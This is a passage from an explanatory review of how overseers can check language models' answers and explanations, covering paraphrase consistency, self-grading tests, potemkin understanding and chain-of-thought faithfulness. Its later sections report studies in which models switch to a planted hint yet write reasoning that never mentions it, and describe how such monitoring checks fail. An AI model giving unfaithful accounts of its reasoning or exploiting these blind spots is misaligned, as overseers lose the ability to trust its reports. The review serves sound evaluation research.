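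Paraphrases that accidentally change the correct answer lower strict accuracy, which requires a model to get every wording right, more than they lower average accuracy. Suppose a model always answers correctly, but 5% of the paraphrases have a different correct answer from the original question. Its average accuracy would appear to be 95%. With ten paraphrases per question, its strict accuracy would appear to be about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

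*Same Question, Different Answers* used automatic checks to discard bad paraphrases, and human annotators agreed with the checks on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they examined. If most of the disagreements were bad paraphrases that the checks had missed, those paraphrases could account for much of the loss of accuracy on GSM8K. When the study also required a second model, GPT-5, to approve each paraphrase, the share of questions whose label differed fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1. For GPT-3.5 it stayed at about 12.7%. Faulty paraphrases may therefore have caused a third to a half of the stronger models' apparent instability on these problems, but almost none of the weakest model's.

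Checking reworded questions by hand is hard at scale. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o mini wrote five versions of nearly 54,000 questions. Marking can also make a model look less stable than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) traces much of the reported sensitivity to rigid marking rules that reject correct answers in unexpected words. It finds much less sensitivity when a language model does the marking, but *JudgeSense* shows that such markers are themselves sensitive to wording.

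### Whether rewording catches more errors

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared resampling with paraphrasing as signals of correctness on 16 models and six benchmarks. They also proposed a third signal, C3, which puts an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before the unchanged question. For example, they began a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace with "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." C3 is high if adding such sentences doesn't change the distribution of answers. The table gives the average AUROC of each signal.

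| Benchmark | Resampling | Paraphrasing | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU (school statistics) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

Paraphrasing did slightly worse than resampling on every benchmark, and Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to paraphrases that changed the meaning. On two sets of factual questions, however, Cox and colleagues found that uncertainty predicted errors better when they spread the samples over several paraphrases. The benefit of paraphrasing therefore seems to depend on the questions, the method and the quality of the paraphrases.

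C3 did best throughout, but it draws 30 answers with the extra sentences and 30 without, so part of its advantage may come from having more samples. By definition, it measures only variation between prompts. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would get a perfect score, and one that guessed in the same proportions every time would get a high score, lowered only by chance differences between the two sets of answers.

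### Financial questions

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) give the most detailed count of such errors when questions are reworded. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four sets. Three sets contain multiple-choice questions from two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam and an exam for market technicians. The fourth, FinQA, requires free-form calculations from financial tables.

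For each question, a model wrote three variants for each of up to ten kinds of change, and another model checked them. Some variants paraphrased the question, translated it, negated it or swapped symmetric conditions in it. Others shuffled the options, relabelled them or reworded the wrong ones. The rest added true background, added irrelevant text, or repeated the question with different instructions for reasoning. Each of the study's 23,170 observations covers one question and one kind of change, and has a consistency score based on the entropy of the original answer and the answers to the variants. A score of 1 means that all the answers match, and Zhang and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.8 as high. The error rates below are calculated from the counts they published.

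| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The odds of an error (wrong answers divided by right ones) were 8.2 times as high when consistency was low. Even so, 60% of the errors were in the high-consistency group, because that group contained 90% of the observations. An overseer who accepted only high-consistency answers would reduce her error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but she would reject 1,577 right answers along with 801 wrong ones.

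Of the 1,213 consistent errors, 77.7% gave the same wrong answer in every variant. The figure was 68.5% for paraphrases and 69.7% for repetition. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a stable preference for particular wrong answers, but their counts suggest that the percentages mostly reflect the format of the questions. The three multiple-choice sets produced 942 of the consistent errors, which is also the number of consistent errors with identical answers throughout, and FinQA produced the other 271. When a multiple-choice question is answered four times, one different answer lowers the score to 0.59, so any score above 0.8 requires all four to match. The FinQA answers may have failed to match only because the same number can be written in several ways. The 68.5% is therefore not evidence that paraphrasing changed the answer in nearly a third of these errors.

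The same arithmetic helps explain why raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1 removed hardly any errors, since a set of four multiple-choice answers can't score between those values. Four matching answers also don't prove that an error is stable, because a model that gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time will give it four times in a row 41% of the time.

Consistent errors were no less common when the question was reworded than when it was repeated. They made up 5.3% of GPT-5.5's observations under paraphrase and 4.9% under repetition. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 6.4% and 5.0%. If paraphrasing changed wrong answers that stay the same under repetition, the paraphrase figures should have been lower. The two models also shared some of these errors.

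The share of errors that were consistent ranged from 48% on the easier CFA exam to 83% on FinQA. The FinQA figure is surprising because the answers are free-form numbers, so wrong answers could easily differ from one another. A model could produce this result by misreading the same row of a table every time, but so could a mistake in the answer key.

### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

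Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested what happens when a change to the prompt misleads a model. He wrote 60 graduate microeconomics problems and a second version of each that added an irrelevant passage, typically about 37 words long, without changing the correct answer. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times at a temperature of zero, both with and without a request to explain. Another model graded the answers and the reasoning against worked solutions. The results below are for prompts that asked for an explanation.

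| | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.622 | 0.491 |
| Correct reasoning | 0.579 | 0.459 |
| Answer follows from the stated reasoning | 0.859 | 0.846 |
| Repeatability over five runs | 0.878 | 0.869 |

Repeatability is 1 if the answer never changes, and drops by 0.2 for each change between runs. The passage reduced the models' correct answers by about a fifth but barely changed the two measures that an overseer could check without an answer key. The models ran at a temperature of zero, which keeps answers repeatable anyway, so a higher temperature might have revealed more uncertainty. But the models' reasoning still led to their answers, so checking an explanation for internal contradictions would rarely have exposed the errors either.

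Thirty-seven of the 38 models became less accurate. Across all versions, accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points for models that reason by default and by 13.9 for those without a reasoning mode, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The passage made the reasoning models slightly less repeatable and the models without a reasoning mode slightly more repeatable. These effects were statistically detectable but were less than 0.02 on the repeatability scale, far too small to flag an individual answer.

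The models' difficulty ratings also gave little warning of these errors. The passage reduced accuracy most on problems they had rated as easy, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 points on those they had rated hardest. Comparing the answers to the two versions would expose many of these errors, because the correct answer is the same in both, but running either version again would not.

### Sentences the models had already seen

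Rewording can also test whether a model does better on text from its training data. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, collected sentences from medical abstracts. Half came from a dataset used to train six of their seven models, and half from abstracts published after training. The models classified each sentence, or a paraphrase of it, as reporting a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship.

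Six of the seven models did no better than guessing, with accuracies between 17% and 25%, and the seventh reached 33%. Accuracy was nearly the same on seen and unseen sentences, and on original wordings and paraphrases. When asked to choose between an original sentence and its paraphrases, the models picked the original 24.8% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. The sentences may have appeared too rarely in training for the models to memorise them, and all seven models are small and old, so the test doesn't rule out memorisation in general. But it does show that equal accuracy on originals and paraphrases is no sign of understanding, because a model can do equally badly on both.

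On 60% to 75% of the questions, depending on the model, the answers were consistently wrong across paraphrases. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues suggest that these sentences are ambiguous. At a temperature of zero, even a slight preference for one category could also produce consistently wrong answers. Six of the seven models were not confident enough for their answers to count as firm beliefs. The base models typically gave their chosen option a probability of only 30% to 35%, and the instruction-trained versions of two of them gave theirs about 40% to 60%.

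### Reasons that contradict each other

An overseer can also ask a model related questions and compare the reasons it gives. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) built an automatic search for contradictions between a model's explanations. They tested it on a neural network trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and to explain its decision.

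The search starts from an explanation the network has given, such as "Snowboarding is done outside." A program turns it into an incompatible statement, for example by deleting "not" or by switching to a sentence pattern typical of a different decision. A second network, trained to generate questions from explanations, then writes a new question that might produce the incompatible statement. The program gives this question to the original network and checks whether the network's explanation matches that statement word for word. In one example, the network was given the premise that a man was snowboarding in midair. It first answered that he was "outside in the snow", but then answered that he was not outside, because "Snowboarding is not done outside."

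The search started from 9,824 test examples and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand and judged 82 of the new questions realistic, which implies about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.5% of the examples. The search probably missed others because it required an exact match. The researchers had found no contradictions when they read through examples by hand.

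Camburu and colleagues point out that when a network's explanations contradict each other, either an explanation fails to describe how the network decided, or the network decided badly in at least one case. The contradiction alone doesn't show which. This matters less to someone who only needs to know whether to trust the explanations, because two incompatible statements about snowboarding can't both be true, and a reader can see that without knowing the correct answer.

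### Whether reasons survive a paraphrase

There is little direct evidence on whether a model keeps the same reasons when only the wording of a question changes. The closest studies mostly use a program to score how similar the text of two explanations is.

*MEDEQUALQA* (2025) compared clinical explanations when only a patient's pronouns changed. Most pairs of explanations were very similar, but in some of the least similar pairs, the model treated a different symptom as decisive. It is hard to tell whether the pronouns caused this or any small edit would have done the same. In a related analysis, *Compared to What?* (2026) re-examined 14 effects of targeted edits that could be distinguished from the variation due to resampling. Twelve could not be distinguished from the variation due to ordinary paraphrasing, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

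The similarity of two explanations' wording is a poor guide to whether the reasons are the same. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), researchers gradually reworded programming tasks by hiding the function's name and then adding jargon. The explanations changed considerably, but more than half of those that changed most still came with code that passed the original tests. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions, its explanations were still 96% as similar as when its answers matched. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

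A direct test would collect several explanations for each of several paraphrases of a question, have people group the explanations by the reason they give, and compare how much the reasons vary within and between wordings. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has nearly this design, with 20 responses from each of 42 models to 30 open-ended requests and their paraphrases. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to different wordings of it. The drop is small, but the scores compare the text of whole responses, so they are weak evidence about whether rewording changes the reasons.

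## Tests of whether a model can use what it explains

A model can give the same explanation across samples and wordings because it has memorised it. Suppose the sentence "water molecules displace heavier ones" appears thousands of times in a model's training text. The model may then give each word a probability close to 100%, so resampling returns the same sentence almost every time, and the model doesn't need to do any arithmetic with molecular weights to write it. Memorising an explanation more thoroughly can make it more stable without improving the model's understanding of it.

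The natural test is to pose a problem whose answer depends on the explanation, such as whether adding methane or carbon dioxide would make air heavier. A model that can only recite the sentence about water has to guess.

An overseer can often work out what an explanation implies without knowing whether it is true. For example, a model that explains that any added gas adds weight should answer that adding methane makes air heavier. A model that gives this answer is using its explanation, but the answer is wrong because methane is lighter than air. Asking a model to apply its explanation to a new problem can therefore show that it is only reciting, but it reveals a misconception only if somebody knows the right answer.

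### Stated rules and next numbers

A program can check whether a model follows its own explanation if the explanation is a formula. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, used number sequences that fit more than one rule. The sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under the rule 4x + 3, but with another 15 under a rule that combines the binary digits of 3x and 3. The researchers told each model which kinds of rule were possible, then asked for the next number in one prompt and the rule in another. They ran the rule to check whether it produced both the sequence and the model's next number.

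At temperature zero, the rule and the number matched 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. Models of the same accuracy that picked at random among the valid answers would have matched 8.5% to 15% of the time. The stated rules were therefore substantially related to the continuations, although a match can't prove that the model used the rule to find the number.

The models were poor judges of their own consistency. When Bartsch and colleagues showed each model the rule and next number it had given, the two older models tended to approve pairs that didn't match, while GPT-4 rejected many that did. On sequences with only one valid continuation, GPT-4 gave the right next number 79% of the time but the exact rule only 59%. It could often continue a sequence without being able to state the rule, which is the opposite of reciting a rule without being able to apply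 it.

### Defining a concept and using it

All three of those models are long out of date, and few explanations are formulas. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary definitions in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They first argued that an exam can test understanding with only a few of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question can expose her mistake.

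Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone set if nobody who misunderstands the concept could answer all of them correctly. In their notation, an interpretation f sorts every statement or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h contains all the interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions for which

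$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all}\ x\in S\ \Rightarrow\ f=f^*,\quad\text{for every}\ f\in F_h$$

A keystone set is a set of questions that people answer correctly only if they understand a concept. Suppose everyone believes either that adding any gas to air makes it heavier or that air's weight depends on which molecules it contains. Then "Is humid air lighter than dry air?" is a keystone set by itself, because only people with the second view get it right. A model that has memorised "humid air is lighter" also gets it right, but holds neither view. The question doesn't show whether the model understands, because the model can be wrong in a way that people are not. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the villages with false fronts, if it answers a keystone set correctly but misinterprets the concept elsewhere.

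The experiment treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They got 94.2% of the definitions right, or 211 out of 224. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly, in three kinds of task:

- Classifying: deciding whether an example fits the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme).
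- Generating: writing a new example that also meets some extra conditions.
- Editing: changing an example so that it fits the concept or no longer does, such as filling in the missing part of a haiku.

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a line that had to rhyme with "out", it chose "soft". It then correctly answered that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme.

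The table gives the share of wrong responses after a correct definition. The rows for each field are simple averages over the seven models.

| Field | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All, as published | 27% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues published a figure of 0.55 for classifying. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so they doubled the error rate to make 1 mean no better than guessing. The figure given here is half the published one, so it is the share of answers that were wrong.

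The failures are common enough to show that a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use, but the overall rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Game theory accounted for 630 of the 791 marked edits, so it largely determines the editing figure. The generating tasks had side conditions that could themselves cause failures. One required a three-by-three table of payoffs with a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain without someone else losing), and could also forbid repeated numbers. Another, read literally, required a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice, which is impossible because both players receive the same payoff whenever they choose the same action. But most of the game theory tasks were feasible, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed only 22% of them.

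### The missing comparison with people

A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, disputes the idea that giving a correct definition shows understanding, even in people. Students memorise definitions to pass exams and then can't apply them, and many people can give good examples of something they can't define. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people, so there is no human failure rate to compare with the models'. The post also objects to using Reddit posts to test for psychological biases, and to the doubling, which it says may make the numbers look bigger.

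The criticism of the doubling is partly mistaken. The post halves all three columns and gets 20% for generating and editing, but the paper had doubled only the classifying figures, so the correct rate for the other two is 40%. The post is right that 0.55 is easy to misread as "wrong more than half the time". It does say that failure rates of 20% to 30% would be some evidence of a real weakness, and that people would probably do better.

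Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated two of these objections. One was that a definition alone is too weak a test of understanding, so they simulated stricter tests that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. The other was that people might fail the tasks too, so they published examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, like the failed rhyme. They chose these examples for that purpose, so the examples show that such mistakes happen, but finding out how often would require a group of people to do the same tasks.

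Without that comparison with humans, the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways no human would remains unproven. An overseer doesn't need the comparison, because she wants to know whether a model that defines a concept well will also use it correctly. These seven models often defined a concept well and then used it incorrectly.

The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones on the same benchmark, so the failure rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The closest to an update is a 2026 study that shares a lead author and includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it uses different tasks, in which models judge their own work.

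### Models that mark their own work

The 2025 study had already used a test of this kind. A model might fail to use a concept because it has a consistent but wrong idea of it, or because it has conflicting ideas of it. To test for conflicting ideas, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each item to the model that had written it and asked whether it was an example. They doubled the rate of disagreement, as before, and called the result "incoherence".

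GPT-4o disagreed with itself on 32% of items and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 30%. The average was 11%, and two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were at 2% or less. But self-agreement did not show which models used the concepts well. DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the edits, which tied for the worst result, while Claude had the best result, failing 29%. DeepSeek-R1 may be consistently wrong about the concepts, or it may have written easy examples, on which it was unlikely to contradict itself.

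A broader version of the test gave a different ranking. Each model wrote new questions related to an exam question it had answered correctly, answered them, and wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer. It then graded all the answers. The grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time on average, and 33% of the time for o3-mini, which had hardly ever contradicted itself about examples. The LessWrong post notes this discrepancy but doesn't explain it. It may arise because the broader test requires a model to introduce a subtle error and then find it. A model fails if the error is too subtle for it to notice, or if the changed answer is still correct.

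Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025), in *Explain-Query-Test*, started from explanations instead. A model explains a concept, turns its explanation into multiple-choice questions with answers, and later tries to answer them without seeing the explanation. They did this with five models and 20 concepts from each of 14 subjects, and also had every question reworded three times. Their stability score for a question and its rewordings is

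$$1-\frac{\text{number of different answers}-1}{4}$$

The average ranged from 0.85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores make the models look more consistent than they are, because a question still scores 0.75 when one of the four answers differs from the rest, and 0.25 when all four are different. GPT-4o could have changed its answer on as many as 20% of the questions and still averaged 0.95, and Gemini could have done so on as many as 60% and still averaged 0.85.

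Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro also found that accuracy was lower than on MMLU-Pro, the exam they took the concepts from. They interpret the drop as a gap between explaining and comprehending. But the two sets of questions differ, and the models wrote both the new questions and the answer key, so flawed questions or answers could also lower the scores. A shared misconception would raise them. For example, a model gets full marks if it wrongly explains that humid air is heavier than dry air, writes a question with "heavier" as the correct answer and later chooses "heavier".

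### More consistent models and medical mistakes

Developers increasingly rely on models to check their own work, as when a coding agent reviews its own changes. This seems to require the model to apply a concept the same way when it writes and when it checks. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured whether ten models did this and whether the more consistent ones made fewer mistakes.

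Each trial starts from a benchmark question. The model names the concept behind the question, such as "opportunity cost", and writes something in response to a specific request. The same model then sees what it wrote in a new prompt and judges whether the text meets the request. This step needs no answer key, although trials based on multiple-choice questions count only if the model got the original question right. There were 12 tests, 491 concepts and 3,951 trials.

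In two tests, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct, then tries to solve the new version. In six others, the model gives examples, non-examples or properties of a concept. In one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch, with attributes such as "clearly marked", and then denied that the line had all of them. The remaining four tests concern answers with reasons. Their results, averaged over the ten models, are below.

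| What the model has to write | What it should then confirm | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer with right reasons | Both are right | 83% |
| A right answer with wrong reasons | The answer is right but the reasons are wrong | 79% |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasons | Both are wrong | 90% |
| A right answer with incomplete reasons | The answer is right but the reasons are incomplete | 46% |

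Guessing would give 50%, so the models were no better than chance at recognizing as incomplete the reasons they had deliberately left incomplete. To compare tests with different chance rates, Mancoridis and Hitzig rescaled agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models' judgments were fairly repeatable. When the researchers reran 200 trials five times each, 92% of the results matched the most common result for that trial.

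They then compared consistency with a set of 215 medical mistakes that models had made in conversations with patients and physicians had confirmed. In one, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness, and the model pursued anxiety as the explanation and put the emergency advice second. For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, the researchers recorded how often the model reproduced the known mistakes (Y), its accuracy on medical exam questions (A) and its average consistency over the 12 tests (C). They fitted the equation

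$$\ln\frac{E[Y]}{1-E[Y]}=\beta_0+\beta_1 A+\beta_2 C$$

where E[Y] is the expected share of mistakes reproduced. If consistency protected against mistakes, β₂ would be negative. It was positive, at 1.116, so more consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after allowing for exam accuracy. A rise of 0.2 in consistency multiplies the odds of reproducing a mistake by about 1.25, which would take a model from 50% to 56%.

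The result has a p-value of 0.036 under two-way clustering, which allows for related errors among results from the same model or on the same concept. This is weaker evidence than 440 model-concept pairs would normally provide, because the pattern lies almost entirely in differences between models. There were apparently only nine models, since Gemini 3 had to be left out. With so few, a more cautious calculation based on the t-distribution gives a p-value of about 0.07.

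### What this means for a single answer

When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model only with itself, they found that a model was not noticeably more likely to reproduce mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently. The coefficient for this link fell to 0.147, with a p-value of 0.66.

Suppose model A has a consistency of about 0.9 and reproduces 60% of the mistakes, while model B has a consistency of about 0.5 and reproduces 40%. Suppose also that within each model, consistency varies from concept to concept but is unrelated to where the mistakes occur. Someone choosing between the models could learn something from their averages. But if an overseer using model A finds that it is unusually consistent about seizures, she has no reason to trust its advice on seizures either more or less.

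The finding of no link within models is uncertain. The spread of the scores implies that each test was run about once for each model and concept. The consistency score for each such pair is therefore a noisy average of a dozen results, and this noise can hide a real link. The margin of error runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so a modest relationship in either direction is possible.

Much of the link between models also depends on the test with incomplete reasons. Without it, the coefficient drops to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236. Mancoridis and Hitzig see a natural connection because many of the medical mistakes are omissions, such as failing to mention when to seek urgent care. But it is hard to tell what this test measures. In the example in its instructions, the question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the supposedly incomplete reason is that only 11 isn't divisible by 2 or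 3. That reason is complete, because any number between 3 and 25 that isn't divisible by 2 or 3 is prime. A model that wrote this answer and then correctly judged the reasoning complete would count as inconsistent.

### Models that tend to answer yes

Ten of the 12 tests end in a yes-or-no question for which "yes" counts as agreement. A model that always answered "yes" would score 1 on all ten. Even if it only guessed on the two multiple-choice tests, its average would be about 0.83, well above the models' average of 0.66 on the medical concepts. A high score may therefore mean that a model applies its concepts consistently, or only that it often answers "yes". Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated these two possibilities.

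A tendency to approve of its own work would not have this effect. In five of the ten tests, the model has to confirm that something is wrong with what it wrote, so a model that approved all its output would fail those five.

No model answered yes every time, but some were clearly stricter than others. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to list attributes that all applied to its example, it later judged that they did only 39% of the time. When it had to include an attribute that didn't apply, it always judged that something was wrong. This looks more like strictness than an unsteady grasp of concepts. Strictness could be reasonable here, because the instructions for one test gave "rose, sunflower, daisy" as a list of examples of a tulip. A model that imitated this list and then correctly rejected the result would lose marks.

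If strict models are also more careful with patients, they would have low consistency scores and reproduce fewer medical mistakes, which is the pattern in the data. Nobody has tested this explanation. A simple test would reverse half of the questions, for instance by asking whether the reasoning is complete, so that agreement sometimes requires a "no". The 2025 incoherence test already had this safeguard, using the same question for examples and non-examples, so a model that always answered yes would have contradicted itself half the time.

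## Experiments on whether a stable explanation is the real reason

A model that applies a concept well can still misdescribe how it reached a particular answer. Such an explanation is unfaithful but may still be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that plausibility can hide unfaithfulness, because people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

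Some researchers have treated stability as a sign of faithfulness. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes measures that do this for explanations that score how much each input word mattered. An explanation counts as more faithful if its scores hardly change when someone alters the input slightly. Explanations in words can be stable without being faithful, or faithful without being stable. Here are four invented models answering the humid-air question.

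| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The model compares molecular weights, and every sample reports this | A note in the prompt gives the answer as "heavier". The model copies it, and every sample gives the reason "water has been added" |
| Unstable | The model has two sound routes. Some samples compare molecular weights, others recall measured densities, and each reports the route it took | The model has memorised "lighter" and attaches a different reason each time |

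The model that copies the note would score perfectly on explanation agreement, while the one with two sound routes to the answer would score lower. Faithfulness depends on how a single explanation relates to the run that produced it, so comparing runs can't establish it. To test for it, researchers have to change something and see what happens to the answer, or look inside the model.

### Planting a cue

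In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned them. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates the test with a question about whether 3! is 3 or 6. Without a suggestion, the model multiplies 1 × 2 × 3 and answers 6. If the user suggests 3, the model writes "3! = 3" and answers 3, without mentioning the suggestion.

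*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) raises the question of what happens when someone combines many samples of such reasoning. Every sample comes from the same prompt, which contains the cue, so they may well agree on the suggested answer and on an invented reason for it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran the test on three small models before criticising it. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question. The researchers then added a hint to the prompt for a randomly chosen different option and ran the model again. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a tag in the prompt's formatting code, or black squares marking an option. If the answer switched to the hinted option, a second model judged whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. The chain of thought left out the hint in at least 80% of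 the switched cases, and almost always when the hint was a tag or black squares.

Models trained to reason at length are more likely to mention a cue that changed their answer, but how often they do so varies with the kind of cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested seven kinds. When a cue changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 59% of the time for one kind, never for another, and between 6% and 34% of the time for the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, mentioned the cue at most 7% of the time for any kind. These rates also depend on who decides what counts as a mention. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one judge rated a set of more recent reasoning models faithful 69.7% of the time, and another rated them faithful 82.6% of the time.

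Leaving out a hint is different from giving a false account. Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation has to compress a great deal of computation into a few sentences, so it may be incomplete without being unfaithful. If so, other samples should sometimes include the hint. They draw many samples, keep the n that switched to the hinted answer, and count the c that mention the hint. The chance that at least one of k explanations mentions it is then

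$$\text{faithful@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 4 out of 32 switched samples mention the hint, one explanation has a 12.5% chance of mentioning it, and a set of eight has a 70% chance of including at least one mention. In the experiment, when the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance approached 90% for one model with 16 explanations but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hints were tags or squares, drawing more samples hardly helped. A model can therefore omit from nearly every explanation the cue that switched its answer, as the model that copies the note does.

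The professor's hint shows another problem with relying on agreement between explanations. If a model mentions the hint in only 13% of samples, there is still an 89% chance that at least one of 16 explanations will mention it. But about 14 of the 16 would leave it out and might well agree with one another, so an overseer who kept the most common reason would discard the two or so that named the real influence.

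The cue test is also becoming less useful, because it works only when a cue changes the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such cues change newer models' answers less and less often. The paper quotes the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which its developer, Anthropic, admitted in 2025 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

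### Cutting and altering the reasoning

If the written reasoning produced the answer, changing the reasoning should sometimes change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on a model with 175 billion parameters. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question and altered them in four ways:

- They cut the chain after each sentence and asked for an answer based on what was left.
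- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, and let the original model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots.
- They had another model reword the beginning, and let the original model continue.

In one question, 30% of people own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must work out what percentage of all people have at least four. It correctly calculated 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so it was clearly using that reasoning.

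On other questions, the model seemed to ignore its reasoning. The scores below for cutting and for mistakes are 0 if the answer never changed, and are higher the more often it changed.

| Questions | Cutting | Adding a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
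| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Replacing the chain of thought with dots gave no improvement over answering directly, so extra computing time alone doesn't explain why reasoning helps. Rewording the chain made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the model's answers did not depend on information encoded in the specific wording. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning than smaller ones did.

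Lanham and colleagues point out that reasons written after the answer is settled can still be faithful. A model might work out the molecular weights before it writes anything and then report them accurately, in which case cutting its explanation short would not change its answer. Unfaithful reasoning may also affect the answer, as when a chain of thought rationalises a planted hint. For faithfulness, *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) requires that the reasoning and the answer take a consistent position and that altering the reasoning influence the output, but a rationalisation that never mentions the hint could meet both conditions.

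### Answers settled before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked inside five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models for signs that the answer was already there. The questions had two possible answers, such as whether a statement about history contains an anachronism. For each question, they recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, just before it began to reason. They averaged these lists over the runs that ended in "yes" and over those that ended in "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

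$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}}$$

The result, w, is a direction in the space of the model's possible activity. The researchers then scored new questions by how closely the model's activity pointed in that direction.

The AUROC for predicting from the model's activity whether a run would end in "yes" or "no" was about 0.99 or higher for anachronisms and for judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for questions about sport, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. The larger Gemma model got 88% of the anachronism questions right, but its AUROC was 0.999, so the activity must have predicted nearly all of its wrong answers too.

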